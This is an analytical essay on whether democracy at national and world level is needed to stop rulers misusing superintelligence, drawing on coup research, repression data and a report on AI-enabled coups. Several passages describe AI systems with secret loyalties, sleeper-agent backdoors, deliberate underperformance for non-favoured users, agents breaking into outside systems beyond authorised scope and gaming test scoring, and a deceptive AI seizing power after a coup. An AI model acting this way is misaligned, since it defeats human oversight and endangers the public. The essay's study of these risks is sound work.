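# Are democratic national governments and a democratic world government needed to keep rulers from misusing superintelligence?

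## What is being claimed, and what does each part assume?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, including strategy, persuasion, weapons design and AI research itself. No such system exists yet, though several companies are trying to build one. People who study how to govern AI worry that it could escape human control, and also that it could obey the wrong person. Some argue that a ruler with bad intentions and an obedient superintelligence could hold power that no army, civil service or electorate could check. They conclude that every state with superintelligence must be a democracy, and that a democratic authority must stand above the states.

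A ruler is whoever controls a state in practice, or controls an AI project that has become more powerful than states, so the head of a company can be a ruler. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcaster in August that he fears a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI while everyone else loses their say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026). Misuse by rulers means using AI to seize or keep power unlawfully, repress a population or subjugate other countries. Democracy means rule by governments that voters can remove and that courts, legislatures and protected rights limit.

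The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave an early and fairly complete statement of the worry in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), published in the *Journal of Democracy*. He argued that a few individuals in control of superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history. He thought such AI would be especially dangerous in the hands of authoritarian regimes, because their leaders act too confidently on a single view of the world and put staying in power ahead of public safety. He also saw a danger in one democracy alone holding the most advanced systems, since democracy there might fail. A few months earlier, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio had counted both mass death and severe harm to human rights and democracy as catastrophes.

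Broken into steps, the argument runs:

1. Somebody may build superintelligence, and it may obey whoever commands it.
2. That command could outweigh all opposition.
3. Some rulers have bad intentions, or acquire them in office.
4. Democracy makes such rulers rarer and restrains those who still reach power.
5. One unrestrained state with superintelligence is enough to endanger all the others.
6. So the world needs an authority above the states, and that authority must itself be democratic.

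### An AI that obeys and an AI that does not

The opening premise makes two predictions, one about what AI will be able to do and one about whether it will obey. Researchers call the obedience part alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue intended goals. Alignment does not specify whose goals those are. A perfectly aligned system controlled by a tyrant pursues the tyrant's goals, so success in alignment research, which most people in the field hope for, also makes this kind of misuse possible.

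Bengio sorts the harms by who is in conflict with whom. A malicious operator who uses AI to influence an election or release a bioweapon is in conflict with society, while the AI does what the operator wants. Misuse by rulers is this kind of harm on the scale of a state. An operator who unwittingly runs a system that discriminates against women is in conflict with the AI. If people lose control of an AI, typically because it has acquired a strong goal of preserving itself, it is in conflict with its operator and everyone else.

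In a democracy, voters, judges and legislators can remove or restrain a president who gives criminal orders to an obedient AI. If the AI obeys nobody, an elected government faces much the same danger as a dictator, although Bengio would expect the elected government to have been more careful beforehand. Measures against one danger can also worsen the other. Bengio gives the example of licensing. If only a few laboratories may work on the most dangerous systems, a runaway AI becomes less likely, but whoever controls those laboratories may gain excessive power.

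The laboratories talk mostly about people losing control of AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. One of their reasons, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control. If they are right, a ruler who thinks he controls a superintelligence may be wrong.

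The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and says the danger lies with the people who control the software. Common Dreams adds that existing systems for mass surveillance, manipulation and automated warfare can already increase the power of governments and corporations. If she is right, the argument's opening premise is false, but much of the case for national democracy still holds, because a government can repress its own people without a superhuman machine. Her view weakens the case for a world authority more, because that case depends on one state being able to overwhelm the rest.

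### How near superintelligence is thought to be

Forecast timelines for advanced AI shortened sharply in the autumn of 2026, though they still differ widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that, if nobody deliberately slows development, 2027 will probably bring an AI so good at research that a company would sooner dismiss its human AI researchers than give it up. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. In April, one member's median forecast for a lesser milestone, the replacement of software engineers, was mid-2028, according to the same group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the developer Anthropic now makes progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI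 causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam is far more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google that show AI coping with much shorter tasks than such forecasts imply, with the gap widening. However, he uses little or no data from Anthropic, the one company METR's estimate concerns, so he and METR could both be right about what they measured. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that "superintelligence is arriving",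 though he also denied that the present path is inevitable. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's Claude model, a proof that other mathematicians had yet to check. Anthropic has delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

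The argument's opening premise claims only that something "may" happen, and these forecasts are more than enough to support that. The early dates are a bigger problem for the remedy, because a world constitution would take a long time to establish and Lifland and colleagues are talking about next year.

### From command to dominance

An obedient superintelligence would let its owner overpower all opposition at home only if AI can do the work for which rulers have always needed people, such as soldiering, policing and administration. A small group could then carry out an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of the state in which AI systems take the place of human supporters. To overpower all opposition abroad, a ruler would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination.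 A ruler could therefore become impossible to remove at home while rival states with comparable AI still kept him in check.

Bengio designed his own proposal around that possibility. Laboratories in several democracies would share their progress, so that if one country fell or one laboratory produced a rogue AI, the others would have systems about as strong. If this balance proved stable, nobody would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would remove most of the case for a world authority. But the balance would never form if the leader's first few months in front were decisive.

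Hardly anyone disputes that some rulers have bad intentions or come to have them. Bengio repeats the old idea that power tends to corrupt, and that vast power corrupts more, so the prospect of commanding superintelligence might corrupt people who began with good intentions. This premise doesn't cover a dictator who causes a disaster through honest overconfidence, because that isn't misuse in the sense defined above. Bengio also praises democracies for weighing many interpretations before they act, but this is an argument about judgment, and a reader could accept it while doubting that elections or courts would stop a determined usurper.

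The premise about democracy relies on two mechanisms, either of which could fail while the other works. Elections and parties filter who reaches office, and courts, legislatures and the next election limit what the winner can do there. The premise has to be a prediction about how actual institutions will perform under a strain they have never faced. If a government that escapes its courts thereby stops being democratic, then "democracies restrain their rulers" is close to true by definition, and we can't infer from it whether a country that is democratic now will restrain a leader who acquires superintelligence. The premise must also cover rulers who hold no public office, such as the head of an AI company, whom national democracy restrains only as long as the state can make the company obey.

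### From one state to all states

Part of the case for looking beyond single states is that the risk of misuse grows with the number of states that have superintelligence. Suppose that each such state has a 1% chance every year of coming under a ruler who would misuse it, and that these chances are independent. The chance of this happening at least once in twenty years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, if one state has the technology, and 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, if ten do. These numbers are invented, but with any constant risk of this sort, good conduct by most of these states becomes less reassuring as their number grows.

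The sum leaves out whether one bad holder is enough to do the damage. If the other nine states can contain the tenth, ten holders look safer than one. So the premise that a single unrestrained state endangers all depends on whether attack or defence is stronger between superintelligent systems, and nobody has observed a conflict between such systems. It may also be impossible to keep the number of holders small. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself.

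Even if one state could endanger all the others, it takes a further step to conclude that states need an authority above them. Advocates of world government took that step about nuclear weapons after 1945. World government here means an authority over all states that can make and enforce binding law, at least in some fields. Global governance is cooperation among sovereign states through treaties and agencies, with no government above them. Bostrom's term "singleton" covers any world order with one highest decision-making agency, whether a democracy, a tyranny or an AI. A state that won a decisive strategic advantage could make itself a singleton without anyone founding a world government, and many who want a democratic world authority want to prevent that outcome.

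The best-known proposals stop short of the argument's conclusion. Bengio wanted an umbrella organisation for the democracies' laboratories, linked to a global body such as the United Nations that would set safety standards for all countries, including undemocratic ones. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, foresaw a more powerful body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate), with authority to inspect, audit and restrict any AI effort above a certain level of capability or computing power. If that body could enforce its restrictions on an unwilling state, it would be a world government for one field. The three also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted they did not know how to design the mechanism.

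In Altman and Brockman's looser proposal of November 2026, developers would agree to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. A ruler who wanted to misuse superintelligence could exploit these gaps.

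### Helping, sufficing and being needed

"Democracy is the answer to misuse" can mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence. Here, M stands for serious misuse by a ruler, and D stands for the presence of the democratic institutions in question.

- The institutions help: the probability of M is lower with D than without it.
- The institutions suffice: with D in place, the probability of M is close to zero.
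- The institutions are needed: without D, the probability of M stays unacceptably high whatever else people try.

Comparisons between democracies and autocracies can support the claim that democracy helps, and a few badly behaved democracies would not refute it. One clear case of a sound democracy whose leader used AI to escape control would greatly weaken the claim that democracy is sufficient. The claim that democracy is necessary is the hardest to defend, because it covers every alternative, including arrangements nobody has tried. A single workable substitute would refute it, even if democracy would be better on other grounds.

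The plainest candidate is not building superintelligence, since rulers can't misuse what doesn't exist. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to prohibit its development and deployment in the United States. But a ban in one country leaves others free to continue, so its supporters soon face the question of who would enforce it on a government that refuses. A world authority is supposed to fill that role.

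### Why the two halves can come apart

The national half of the argument draws on the first four premises and concludes that each state with superintelligence should be a democracy. The world half adds the danger that one state poses to all the others. Someone who thinks that states with comparable AI will deter one another, or that treaties and inspections can contain this danger, can accept the national half and reject the world half. The world half would also be much less urgent if every state with superintelligence were a stable democracy. But a democracy can't make other states democratic by reforming itself, and the states least likely to become democratic are the ones an outside authority would most need to constrain.

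National democracy might instead prove too weak to restrain a leader who commands superintelligence. That would strengthen the case for an authority above the states, because only an outside power would be left to restrain such a leader. It would also weaken the case for making that authority democratic, at least as a guarantee against misuse. If elections and courts could not restrain a president, it is unclear why they would restrain a world executive who has more power and faces no outside power able to resist. Someone who defends the whole argument therefore has to believe that democratic checks are strong enough to trust in a world government but too unreliable, or too unevenly spread, to trust in national ones.

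## How could a ruler use superintelligence to escape control?

When judges annul a decree or voters dismiss a president, the decision takes effect because soldiers, officials and ordinary workers stop obeying the person who lost. A superintelligence that obeyed the ruler could remove that check by doing those people's work.

### Why rulers have needed other people

No dictator can fight, collect taxes and run the power stations on his own. The people who do these things for him can refuse, work slowly, leak his plans or join his rivals, so he has to keep enough of them on his side.

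Selectorate theory is a formal account of this dependence. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader can keep a small coalition loyal with private rewards, but in a large coalition each person's share is too small to matter, so the leader does better with policies that benefit the public. For example, $1 billion split among a hundred generals gives each $10 million, while the same sum split among ten million voters gives each $100.

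If machines did the supporters' work, the winning coalition would shrink towards the ruler alone, and he would no longer have to reward anybody, privately or publicly. This is an extrapolation from the theory, and political scientists dispute some of the evidence for the theory itself. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, criticise the claim that most of democracy's effects come from the size of the winning coalition. They show that the statistical technique behind it biases the results by leaving out relevant variables. Their criticism doesn't apply to the simpler observation that rulers need supporters.

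In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats coups as coordination games, in which each officer wants to be on the winning side and so does what he expects the others to do. He rejects the idea that they resemble battles or elections, according to a review in War on the Rocks. Officers can rarely tell during a coup whether it is succeeding, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how dangerous it is for them to guess wrong. Plotters exploit this uncertainty by bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides, which Singh calls "making a fact". He also found that plotters of higher rank succeed more often, according to Australian Outlook.

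The same mechanism protects a mature democracy. Its soldiers stay loyal partly because they expect other soldiers to stay loyal, so a general who wants to seize power has to change everyone's expectations at once.

In the theoretical model in Capozza's *When Coups Win*, a faction's weight depends on its arms, its position in the chain of command and its closeness to the seat of power, and having more people adds nothing. Capozza also argues that coups succeed about half the time because plotters wait until the odds justify the risk of execution. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts about a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year after 2010. If Capozza is right, a technology that made coups easier might at first increase the number of attempts while hardly changing the success rate.

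### Singular loyalty

The most detailed account of how AI could end this dependence is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the AI strategy institute Forethought. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion, public administration and cyberattack, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. Such AI would create three new risk factors, which they call singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

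AI systems have singular loyalty if they obey one person or small group above the law. A ruler has to earn human soldiers' loyalty and can lose it, but developers could train an AI workforce to be permanently loyal. Forethought does not expect singular loyalty by default, because legislators, courts and the press would push for military and government systems that follow the law. But a head of state has an obvious reason to want systems that follow him, even before he considers seizing power.

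In one of the report's scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to give them orders. The developers, in a hurry, train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations, even though nobody has planned a coup.

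Military AI today follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. To block a coup, an autonomous weapon would have to judge for itself whether an order was legal, and sometimes refuse one that its commander swore was lawful. Many people would be reluctant to give a weapon that much discretion, and a ruler could present his demand for obedience as ordinary caution about machines.

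AI that is loyal only to the ruler could make an unlawful order much more likely to succeed. Suppose a president needs ten army and police units to carry out such an order, and each will comply with probability 0.7, independently of the rest. The probability that all ten comply is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. If AI that always obeys the president replaces eight of the units, only two can still refuse, and the probability rises to 0.7², or 0.49, even though the president hasn't persuaded anyone.

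The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that units decide independently, whereas the officers Singh describes watch one another. At the extreme, if all ten units move together, they comply with probability 0.7, and replacing eight of them changes nothing. If they move together half the time and decide separately the other half, the replacement raises the probability from about 0.36 to about 0.60, a much smaller gain than under independence. Assuming independence can also underestimate the effect of the replacement. Two human units that see eight obedient ones beside them will probably be more willing to comply than before, which would raise the probability above 0.49.

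The president may also not need all ten units. If any six would do, and the others stood aside, ten independent human units would already give him a probability of about 0.85 of getting enough support. Forethought points out that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions, where these could keep other forces from intervening. In such cases, a ruler might need to automate only a small part of the army. Capozza's model suggests that a machine guard around the capital could be more useful to him than many robot brigades at the border.

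### Secret loyalty and exclusive access

A head of state can demand singular loyalty openly, by appealing to his office. Someone without that authority could try to give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they serve him while appearing to serve others. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies. In its example, a chief executive has replaced his engineers with AI systems that obey him. Without any human employee needing to know, he tells them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that generation builds the same loyalty into its successors. An army eventually buys one of them.

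Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", language models whose real goal stays hidden until they can act on it. These experiments make hidden loyalties credible, but they don't show that such a loyalty would survive many generations of redesign or go undetected by auditors with equally good AI. Forethought's scenario is most convincing if the company is far ahead of everyone who might inspect its work.

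Exclusive access means that only a few people can use certain capabilities. Forethought describes how access could become this concentrated in two stages. First, few organisations can afford to develop the most advanced AI, and there could be even fewer if costs keep rising or a government merges the leading projects. The leader may also extend its lead once AI does AI research better than people. Second, executives or officials inside the leading organisation can reserve the best systems for themselves and plausibly cite security as the reason.

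The report estimates that by 2030 a company might be able to run the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The calculation assumes that AI will by then get as much work out of each computing operation as the human brain does, and that it will work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800. The estimate is very uncertain. The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom, the same spread as in the report's figures for the brain, which run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

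At the top of the range, the ruler's research staff would be far larger than the whole world's. At the bottom, it would be a quarter of the roughly 20 million full-time researchers and developers now working worldwide, although any single field, such as weapons design, employs only a fraction of them. Forethought adds that superior skill could multiply the AI's output by ten or more. Speed would also help, since a system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops does a month of human thinking in a day. But a given stock of chips can run either many copies at human speed or fewer copies faster, so we can't simply multiply the number of copies by the speed.

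Each of the three factors makes the others easier to bring about. A president with sole use of a superhuman adviser could ask it how to get loyal robots past the legislature. An executive whose AI staff obey only him can have them build secret loyalties into other AI systems. A secretly loyal system can do its best work for the person it serves and deliberately perform worse for everyone else, so he has exclusive access to its full abilities even if his opponents use the same product.

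### From advantage to power

Forethought describes four ways to take over a state with military AI:

- A leader orders robot forces to carry out a coup, and they obey because their designers put his orders above the law.
- A developer who built secret loyalties into the forces activates them.
- A group with far better cyber capabilities than anyone else hacks the forces, disables some and commands the rest. This becomes easier if one company's AI has designed most of the systems, because they may then share the same weaknesses.
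- A leader or company secretly builds a new force.

The last route is the only one that works if the army has not already automated itself. Raising a private army has always taken many people and a long time, so governments could notice and stop it. In the report's illustration, a company has replaced its employees with robots and built a huge industrial base. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of small drones, which attack military and political leaders.

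A ruler could also take the more familiar route of winning office lawfully and then removing the checks on his power one at a time. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent for every minor offence while leaving his friends alone. He could use it to replace officials who might talk to the press or refuse to cooperate, including those at the electoral commission. Superintelligence would also give him help that no rival could match in writing campaign messages and finding constitutional loopholes.

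AI revenue might also make a ruler less accountable to the public. Governments funded by oil or minerals tend to become less accountable than those funded by taxes on citizens, a pattern political scientists call the "resource curse." Forethought suggests that the same could happen to a state funded by taxes on AI companies. In terms of selectorate theory, the ruler would need fewer people's support and have less reason to keep everyone else productive.

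Another of the report's scenarios closely fits Singh's theory. An army is still made up of human soldiers, but most of them consult the same AI adviser. A few officers hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Past plotters had to seize a radio station and hope that people believed the broadcast, but these officers can reach each soldier privately through a source he already trusts. This may be the easiest route, because the plotters only need to control what soldiers believe about each other and can do without robots or a loyal army.

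### Repression with the AI that exists

Present-day AI cannot replace an army, but governments already use it to watch and police their citizens. The best evidence of its effect comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) identified about 28,000 contracts that public security agencies had awarded to facial-recognition firms, among nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. It compared these with 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news in Chinese prefectures from 2014 to 2020.

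Local authorities in China bought more facial recognition after unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies) was followed by a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Places with more unrest might have bought more anyway, so the researchers also made an estimate using only the unrest they could predict from local weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in the country that day. That gave an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

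It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because places with more unrest buy more of it. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that tends to bring on unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI. One extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. The cut was about half where authorities had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools had no clear effect, which counts against the explanation that well-run places have both more technology and less protest.

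A year after a police department bought the AI technology, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of its recruits worked at desks. So AI was already replacing some of the patrol officers a ruler would otherwise need, although people still had to act on what it found.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The weather is close to random, but officials chose where to buy AI, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. The central estimate is also not statistically significant at the usual level in two of its four versions. Censorship may distort the news reports, though the pattern was similar for protests, demands and threats taken separately. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

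Political demand for surveillance also strengthened the industry that supplied it. Within two years of a first security contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, and some of these were for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are the most likely to import surveillance AI, and are especially likely to buy it from China after unrest at home. The imports coincide with a broader decline in these countries' institutions but may not have caused it, since a government that is already dismantling its courts may also want better surveillance. Still, these findings suggest that a ruler needn't lead the world in AI to benefit from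 it.

### Robots, factories and strikes

All this evidence concerns AI that helps a government to use its police. A ruler who wanted to do without police, soldiers and workers altogether would also need robots, which the economy may be slow to produce. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once factories make them in large numbers. It also says that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. By its figures, knowledge workers make up only 20 to 30% of the global labour force, so a ruler who had automated all their jobs would still depend on the other 70 to 80%, including dockers, electricians and lorry drivers, who could bring a country to a halt by refusing to work.

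New factories also need land, power, machine tools and metals, and other people control most of these at the start. Forethought thinks a fully automated project could keep its weapons production secret. That seems plausible for small drones made in an existing factory. It seems less plausible for an army large enough to hold a country, unless the ruler has first built up the industry for an innocent purpose.

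But a ruler can gain a great deal of freedom while he still needs some people's help. He might need 20,000 people where he once needed a million, and he could afford to pay 20,000 very well. Surveillance would help him find the organisers of a strike before it began. So the physical bottleneck is a good reason to doubt that one person could soon rule alone, but it casts much less doubt on whether a small, well-paid group could rule everyone else. This middle stage would resemble the autocracies we already know, with a smaller winning coalition.

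### Rivals who catch up

A plotter with exclusive access to superintelligence has an advantage only until somebody else has comparable AI. If several companies and branches of government are close behind, he might lose that advantage before he could use it. A legislature with its own advanced AI could examine the president's military systems, and other companies' systems could watch for intrusions.

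How reassuring this is depends on how fast the leader moves. If AI made the leader's research ten times faster, and the nearest rival reached the same speed six months later, the leader would make five years of progress at the old pace during those six months. The rival would make half a year's, so the gap would grow by four and a half years. At the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, the gap would grow by only six months. Theft of the kind that Lifland and colleagues expect from China could close the gap quickly.

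Even a short lead in AI might be enough for a ruler to secure his power at home, because once he has taken over the state he can shut down his domestic rivals or seize their computers. Foreign rivals are harder to suppress. They may deter him from attacking them, but they have little power to restore his country's courts, and they may prefer to trade with him. What they did later would partly determine whether his regime could last indefinitely, an outcome that writers on AI call lock-in.

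Some routes don't require a technological lead over rivals. A commander-in-chief whose robot soldiers obey him above the law has an advantage over his own citizens even if ten other countries have identical robots. Forethought says that a single dominant project would make AI-enabled coups significantly more likely, but that the risk would remain serious with several projects. It recommends, among other things, that armies buy from more than one developer. This protects better against secret loyalties than against a president who demands that every developer's systems be loyal to him alone.

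### AI that does not obey the ruler either

Incidents at AI companies in 2026 suggest that a ruler's AI might not obey him. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations during security tests, although nobody had authorised them to attack real targets. Anthropic had set up its tests wrongly. METR investigated the OpenAI case and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI later shelved the release of another model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the companies that build these systems can't keep them within bounds, a ruler can't be sure of doing better.

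Still, an AI that oversteps its orders won't necessarily refuse them. A general whose troops storm the wrong building has trouble controlling them, but he has no reason to think they would refuse to storm parliament. The agents in these incidents broke into systems they had no right to enter, so the incidents give little reason to expect that AI will stop a coup out of respect for the law. But they involved systems short of superintelligence in artificial settings, and training could make AI more obedient to either its operator or the law before any ruler can attempt a coup.

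An unreliable AI system might also be good enough for a reckless ruler. Suppose the eight AI units in the ten-unit example run on one system, which either obeys or does nothing. The president's chance of success is then 0.49 multiplied by the probability that the system obeys. His chance was about 0.03 with ten independent human units, so replacing eight of them improves it if the system is more than about 6% likely to obey.

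That sum assumes that a disobedient AI would, at worst, do nothing. A superintelligence with goals of its own might obey throughout the coup and then remove the ruler. Forethought expects that a coup using such deceptive systems could well succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. The ruler would have made this easier by getting rid of the soldiers and officials who could have switched it off. A cautious leader who understood the danger might decide against the attempt, but the overconfident autocrats Bengio fears are less likely to be deterred.

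## Are democratic governments less likely to misuse it?

The best evidence on who would misuse superintelligence is how governments have used soldiers and police. Democracy could have improved that record by affecting who reaches office (selection) or by limiting what they can do there (constraint). Superintelligence could weaken constraint, because a ruler whose machines have replaced his soldiers and officials may be able to ignore a court. Selection could still matter, because he must first get into a position to command the machines.

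### Killing by governments

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel made the best-known attempt to count the people governments have killed. His word "democide" means, roughly, the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents carrying out official policy. It covers genocide, deliberate famine, deaths in labour camps and the indiscriminate bombing of cities, but not soldiers who die in battle. In *20th Century Democide*, Rummel put the total for 1900 to 1987 at almost 170 million, compared with about 38.5 million battle deaths. He attributed about 1% of all these deaths, or some 2 million, to democide by democracies.

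This gap exists partly because democracies were scarce for most of the century. Even in 1975 there were only 36. But they included the United States and most of Western Europe, so 1% is still far below democracies' share of the world's population.

Rummel's figures have serious flaws. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, found that those for communist Yugoslavia rested largely on hearsay and claims by highly biased authors. Demographic research pointed to far fewer deaths. Rummel had also assumed that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out, which is doubtful when the highest guesses are very far from the lowest. After Rummel published a rebuttal, Dulić (2004), in *A Reply to Rummel*, objected that it avoided the central issue of source quality. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff argued that Rummel almost always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. But in *The Comparative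 Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide* (2017), she credits him with reporting ranges and says nobody can collect unimpeachable data on this subject for the whole world.

Rummel's errors would have to be enormous to reverse the comparison. If he had overstated the killing by non-democracies threefold and got the democracies right, non-democracies would still have killed about 56 million people and democracies about 2 million. He may have undercounted killings by democracies, though. He later raised his overall total to 262 million, partly because he added more deaths under colonial rule, and several colonial powers, including Britain and France, held competitive elections at home.

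It is harder to say how much of the difference is due to democracy itself. Rummel's slogan is that power kills and absolute power kills absolutely. Harff objects that this treats a probabilistic relationship as categorical. Rummel did test the relationship statistically, although Harff says she knows of no such test. He found a correlation of 0.55 between how totalitarian a regime was and the logarithm of the number of its own people it killed. That is strong by the standards of political science, but it leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained.

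Most dictators are not mass murderers on the scale of Stalin or Mao. Fifteen regimes committed nearly nine-tenths of the killing in Rummel's original total. Harff gives Saudi Arabia as an example of a very authoritarian state whose executions number only in the hundreds. Her democratic counterexample is Sri Lanka, where elected leaders authorised military squads in 1989 and 1990 to hunt down members and suspected supporters of a rebel party. The squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people.

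Harff's own statistical test accounts better for other causes. Harff (2003) took 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, and asked why 35 of them led to genocide or to politicide, the mass murder of people for their politics. When the other risk factors she identified were present, such a crisis was three and a half times as likely to end in mass murder under an autocracy as under a democracy. Hazlett (2011) re-examined the model in *New Lessons Learned?* and concluded that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments, so the figure is better read as a description of past crises than as a prediction. The figure also leaves out any tendency of democracies to avoid such crises.

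### Repression at home

Rulers can misuse superintelligence without killing anyone, for example by jailing opponents and closing newspapers. The political scientist Christian Davenport has written about the "domestic democratic peace", the idea that democracies are less likely to restrict speech, movement and association or to use arrest, torture and killing. *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, his study of 137 countries from 1976 to 1996, found that democracy generally reduced both killing and political restrictions, but that the process of becoming a democracy tended to increase them.

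Davenport and Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, studied how human rights violations varied with the level of democracy over the same period, using methods that don't assume a straight-line relationship. More democracy made no difference to violations below a certain level, but above that level violations fell roughly in proportion as democracy rose. A dictator who permits a tame opposition party would therefore not be much safer to trust with superintelligence than one who permits none.

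Both findings are a problem for plans to turn autocracies into democracies quickly, before they acquire superintelligence. A country might become more repressive during the transition and stop short of the level at which democracy starts to help. Harff says that failed attempts at democratisation contributed directly to mass murder in Rwanda and Burundi.

Hill (2013), in *The Concept of Personal Integrity Rights in Empirical Research*, accepts that the link between democracy and less repression is very robust, but argues that it is partly true by definition. Researchers usually count freedom to speak and organise as part of democracy, so a government that jails its critics is rated both more repressive and less democratic. This objection has less force against the evidence on mass killing, since a researcher can classify a government by its elections and legislature without knowing how many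 people it has killed.

Hill also found an inconsistency in how researchers treat executions. They generally judge violations by international standards, but they leave out the death penalty where domestic law allows it. Counting legal executions would make China and some democracies, such as the United States, look worse.

Researchers know less about why democracies repress less. *Democracy and State Repression*, a thesis that Davenport supervised, argues that because the finding is so strong, scholars have become overconfident about its causes, which nobody has properly tested. Attempts to separate the parts of democracy suggest that competition for office reduces repression more than formal limits on the executive do, although no single part works well without the others. These results don't show whether selection or constraint is responsible, because competition can both keep a cruel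 candidate out of office and make a cruel president behave so that he is re-elected.

### Who reaches office

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that malevolent people are more likely to seek power and are often good at getting it. By malevolent they mean having high levels of four "dark" personality traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples.

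The historical evidence for this is suggestive at best. It comes from biographies of men already known to have been murderous, so we can't use it to estimate how many leaders with similar personalities did little harm. Charm, ruthlessness and a talent for manipulation help in election campaigns as well as in coups, and the evidence doesn't show how much better elections are at keeping such people out of power.

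Democracies can be better at keeping malevolent people out of power and still be more likely to have a malevolent ruler at some point, because they may change rulers more often. Suppose 1% of people are malevolent, and a malevolent person is ten times as likely as anyone else to become ruler in a dictatorship but only five times as likely in a democracy. The chance that a given ruler is malevolent is then about 9% in the dictatorship and 5% in the democracy. If the dictatorship has two rulers over fifty years and the democracy has ten, the chance of at least one malevolent ruler is about 18% for the dictatorship and 39% for the democracy.

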